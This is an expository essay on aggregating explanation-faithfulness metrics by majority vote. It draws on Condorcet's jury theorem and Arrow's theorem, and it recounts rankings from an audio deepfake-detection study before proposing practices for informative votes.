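A majority vote can be right more often than any of the metrics it combines. This depends on how often each metric is right and whether the metrics make the same mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785, a vote between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as voters are added.

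Suppose $n$ metrics each compare two explanation methods, one of which is more faithful. If $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority picks the right method is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five metrics err independently and each is right with probability 0.7, their majority vote is right with probability 0.84. If each is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.32, which is worse than any single metric, and adding more such metrics would lower it further.

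The threshold of one half applies only to a choice between two methods. With four methods, a metric might pick the best one with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If five such metrics vote independently and ties are broken at random, the best method wins with probability 0.51. A metric that is wrong more often than right can therefore still be useful in a vote, provided its wrong answers are spread over several methods.

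Nobody knows $p$ for real faithfulness metrics, and it probably varies with the methods being compared. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) makes this point about people, who may be right about most questions but usually wrong about a particular type. Average Drop likely has the same problem, because it is biased towards large heatmaps and so will tend to be wrong when the less faithful method produces the flatter maps.

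The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer, and there may be none if the metrics measure different things. The winner is then a compromise between those things, and adding metrics doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

### Metrics that share their mistakes

Suppose three of the five metrics with $p = 0.7$ always agree. Those three decide every vote, so the majority is right with probability 0.7, no better than a single metric. Even one duplicate makes the vote less reliable. If two of the five always agree and the rest are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.78, the same as for three independent metrics.

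Metrics computed separately can still make correlated mistakes. Votes that don't influence one another are still correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Faithfulness metrics usually share the model, the test inputs and often the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the rankings from both deletion and insertion depend strongly on that value, so an unsuitable one can skew the results of both tests.

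Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how much shared evidence limits the reliability of a vote. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors would reduce mistakes in interpreting the hair but wouldn't make it less misleading. As the number of jurors grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

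For example, suppose several metrics use the same fill, which is suitable with probability 0.8. Each metric is right with probability 0.8 if the fill is suitable and 0.3 if it isn't, which averages to 0.7 as before. Five of these metrics give a correct majority with probability 0.79 instead of 0.84. Adding more metrics hardly helps, because the probability stays below 0.81 and approaches 0.80 as their number grows.

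In the audio study by Grinberg and colleagues, four of the six metrics in the main table (Average Increase, Average Drop, Average Gain and Input Fidelity) multiply the recording by the heatmap. All four use the same two detector outputs, one for the intact recording and one for the multiplied recording. If the multiplication distorts the sound in a way that misleads the detector, it affects all four scores.

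The overlap looks larger in a classification by Shanklin and colleagues, who sort metrics by what they test. The first group tests whether changing the marked parts changes the output. The second tests whether the output holds when the marked parts remain or the others change. The third tests whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the changes. The positive perturbation test belongs to the first group, the negative test and all four keep-only scores belong to the second, and the study has no metric from the third.

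If an insertion test and a negative perturbation test use the same fill and cover the full range, they run the model on the same images in opposite orders, so including both would count the same result twice. Guo and colleagues rely on this equivalence in their proof about DeepFaith, but they include both tests among their ten metrics. Their negative test does differ in that it stops once the prediction changes significantly. Of the other eight metrics, four (deletion, positive perturbation, Region Perturbation and IROF) remove the highest-ranked parts first, and four correlate scores with changes in the output. DeepFaith's average rank is therefore based on about three kinds of test, not ten independent ones.

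A high correlation between two metrics suggests that one may be redundant, but doesn't prove it. Stassin and colleagues treat metrics as potentially redundant when Kendall's tau is above 0.9, which means that they agree on the order of at least 95% of the pairs of methods. Two accurate metrics would also agree this often. A vote is less reliable when its metrics make the same mistakes, and detecting those mistakes requires cases with a known answer, such as a network built to follow a known rule.

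### Recounting the audio study

Researchers can combine rankings in several ways. Under **plurality**, which is what a majority vote means in this field, the method with the most first places wins. Under the **Borda count**, each method earns points for its place in every ranking, which is equivalent to adding up its ranks and choosing the method with the lowest total. Under **pairwise majority**, methods are compared two at a time, and the one that does better on more metrics wins. With only two methods, the three rules always agree.

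The table applies them to the six metrics in the audio study's main table. The scores are from the study, and all the other figures were calculated for this recount. The last two rows give the positive area minus the negative area, and higher values are better.

| | GATR | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places, either dataset | **4** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank sum, ASVspoof 2019 (lower is better) | **11** | 12 | 21 | 16 |
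| Rank sum, In-the-Wild (lower is better) | 12 | **11** | 18 | 19 |
| Difference in area, ASVspoof 2019 | 12.34 | **17.50** | 4.80 | 2.75 |
| Difference in area, In-the-Wild | 13.01 | **24.25** | 16.52 | 6.30 |

GATR wins by plurality on both datasets. Because it comes first on more than half of the metrics, it also beats every rival in pairwise comparisons. But GradientSHAP has a lower (better) rank sum on In-the-Wild, and the two methods tie at 23 over both datasets. Coming last on the positive test and Average Gain raises GATR's rank sum but doesn't affect the plurality vote, which counts only first places.

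Rank sums have a different weakness, also present in these results, because adding a third method can reverse the order of two others. If the study had left out DeepSHAP, the sums on In-the-Wild would be 10 for GATR and 11 for GradientSHAP, and GATR would win. DeepSHAP ranks between the two on both metrics that GradientSHAP wins. Including it therefore adds two to GATR's total and nothing to GradientSHAP's, although it gives no evidence about which of the two is more faithful.

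GradientSHAP clearly leads on the difference between the two areas on both datasets, and GATR comes third on In-the-Wild. If the perturbation tests count as one vote and the keep-only scores as another, GradientSHAP wins the first and GATR the second, so the test on partly fake recordings decides the result. GATR scores better than GradientSHAP on every measure in that test, but DeepSHAP has the best RMA, while GATR has the best RRA.

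With RRA, GATR wins by two votes to one. With RMA, each of the three methods gets one vote. Pairwise comparisons don't settle the tie on In-the-Wild either:

| Family of metrics | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (difference in area) | GradientSHAP (24.25) | DeepSHAP (16.52) | GATR (13.01) |
| Keep-only (Average Drop) | GATR (21.98) | GradientSHAP (26.16) | DeepSHAP (26.35) |
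| Known regions (RMA) | DeepSHAP (0.45) | GATR (0.44) | GradientSHAP (0.40) |

GATR beats GradientSHAP on two of the three families, GradientSHAP beats DeepSHAP on two, and DeepSHAP beats GATR on two. Grad-CAM loses to all three, so majority voting produces no winner. The cycle among the other three shows that a minor choice between two measures can determine whether any method wins. It isn't evidence that the methods are equally faithful, because it depends on a difference of 0.01 in RMA, on which all four methods score about as well as a flat heatmap.

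### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet knew about such cycles, and they also occur when researchers compare other kinds of systems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for them in a benchmark of 23 language models on 57 school and university subjects. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. On these three metrics, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two to one. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of metrics and models, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

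Rank sums avoid cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In the same benchmark, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 on world history, but fell below it when Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to the comparison. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings can avoid all such problems. His theorem applies whenever there are at least three candidates and at least two voters. For metrics, it concerns rules that turn every possible combination of rankings into one overall ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

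1. If every metric ranks method A above method B, the overall ranking does too.
2. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two methods.
3. No single metric always determines the overall order.

Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle. Rank sums always produce an overall ranking, possibly with ties, but they break the second condition, as removing DeepSHAP shows. Plurality breaks it too, because if a slightly altered copy of GATR took two of GATR's four first places, GATR, the copy and GradientSHAP would tie with two each.

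A vote can still be meaningful despite the theorem, which shows only that each rule must fail for some combination of rankings. That combination may not occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues studied patterns that rule out cycles. In one of them, called single-peaked, the candidates can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one candidate highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if faithfulness metrics differed only in the size of heatmap they scored highest, the methods could be arranged by heatmap size, and an odd number of metrics could not produce a cycle.

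They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from the language benchmark. In 1,426 of them, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. A researcher can run the same check on a set of explanation methods before choosing a voting rule. The In-the-Wild rankings above fail this check. In single-peaked rankings, at least one of any three methods never comes last among the three, but each of the three methods in the cycle comes last once.

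Arrow's theorem concerns whether the overall ranking is consistent, not whether it is correct. If all the metrics share a bias, they may rank the methods in the same wrong order, and every reasonable voting rule will reproduce that order.

### Benchmarks that combine rankings

Some recent benchmarks of explanation methods combine many rankings into one leaderboard. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced Meta-Rank, which compares eight methods in 26 test cases. Each case combines a dataset, a convolutional network and a removal order, either positive or negative. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they computed the share of cases $P_{p>q}$ in which $p$ ranked higher, then looked for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

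$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P_{p>q}}{1 - P_{p>q}}$$

For instance, a method that beats another in 18 of 26 cases should score 0.81 higher. Eight methods give 28 such equations for only eight scores, so the scores are generally a best fit, not an exact solution. The formula also gives an infinite difference if one method beats another in every case, so such pairs need special treatment.

Gradient × input came first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, and deconvolution last with −3.97. By the formula, the difference between the top two corresponds to Gradient × input winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 or 15 of the 26. The leaderboard is therefore much stronger evidence that the best methods beat the worst than that Gradient × input beats Integrated Gradients.

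Duan and colleagues also compared the rankings from positive and negative perturbation on nine combinations of dataset and network. None of the correlations exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. Combining the two tests gives a broad average, but a separate leaderboard for the positive test would better show which method finds the parts of the input a network's prediction depends on.

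They acknowledge that removing pixels can bias the results, and expect more varied test cases to cancel out the bias. That would work if the bias favoured different methods in different cases. If it always favours compact heatmaps, as the random rectangle suggests for some tests, adding cases won't remove it. Counting each later stage of a network's training as a separate case would also mostly duplicate votes, because the rankings hardly changed between those stages.

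### The case for voting

Researchers who vote can reply that the alternatives also depend on debatable choices. Relying on one metric gives it all the weight, and averaging scores requires a common scale. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which offers voting rules for comparing language systems, criticises benchmarks for averaging metrics that measure different things. In the audio study, Average Drop on In-the-Wild varies by 7.98 percentage points between methods, while Input Fidelity varies by 0.397 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Average Drop would dominate a sum of the raw numbers. Rescaling both to the same range would help, but a single very poor method could then leave little difference between the others' scores.

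A vote avoids this problem and is transparent, because anyone with the published scores can repeat the count, try another voting rule and see which metrics the winner lost on.

Voting also limits the damage from one faulty metric. GATR ranks first on four of the six metrics and GradientSHAP on the other two, so GATR would still win without any one of them. Voting doesn't protect against a fault shared by a whole family of metrics. Without the four keep-only scores, the two methods would tie, with GATR first on the negative test and GradientSHAP first on the positive test.

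These are good reasons to prefer a vote to an average of unlike numbers, but they don't show that the winner is faithful. A vote can be reasonable evidence of faithfulness if researchers design it to expose duplicate metrics and narrow wins.

### What makes a vote informative

1. Fix the metrics, their settings and the voting rule before computing any scores. Otherwise, a researcher can choose the winner by adding similar metrics. Three more versions of the positive test that favoured GradientSHAP would turn GATR's lead of four to two into a loss by five to four.

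2. Give each family of metrics one vote. Several versions of the same test can still be useful within a family, since repeating a test with different suitable fills and random seeds can average out some of the measurement error. Deciding which metrics form a family takes judgement, so researchers should explain their grouping and check whether another one changes the winner.

3. Include a random heatmap and a flat one among the candidates. On the audio data, a flat heatmap would take first place on Average Drop and Input Fidelity from GATR and, if the other four winners stayed the same, create a three-way tie. A metric that ranks an uninformative heatmap first should lose its vote.

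4. Report the margins with confidence intervals. One way is to resample the test inputs many times, repeat the whole vote on each sample and give the share of samples in which each method wins. If two methods are too close to separate on a metric, as GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP may be on Average Gain for In-the-Wild, they should share its vote. Resampling measures the effect of chance but can't reveal a bias that affects every sample.

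5. Report the metrics that the winner lost, as Grinberg and colleagues do. Someone who wants to know which moments the detector needs has a reason to look closely at GradientSHAP, which won the positive test, even though GATR won the vote.
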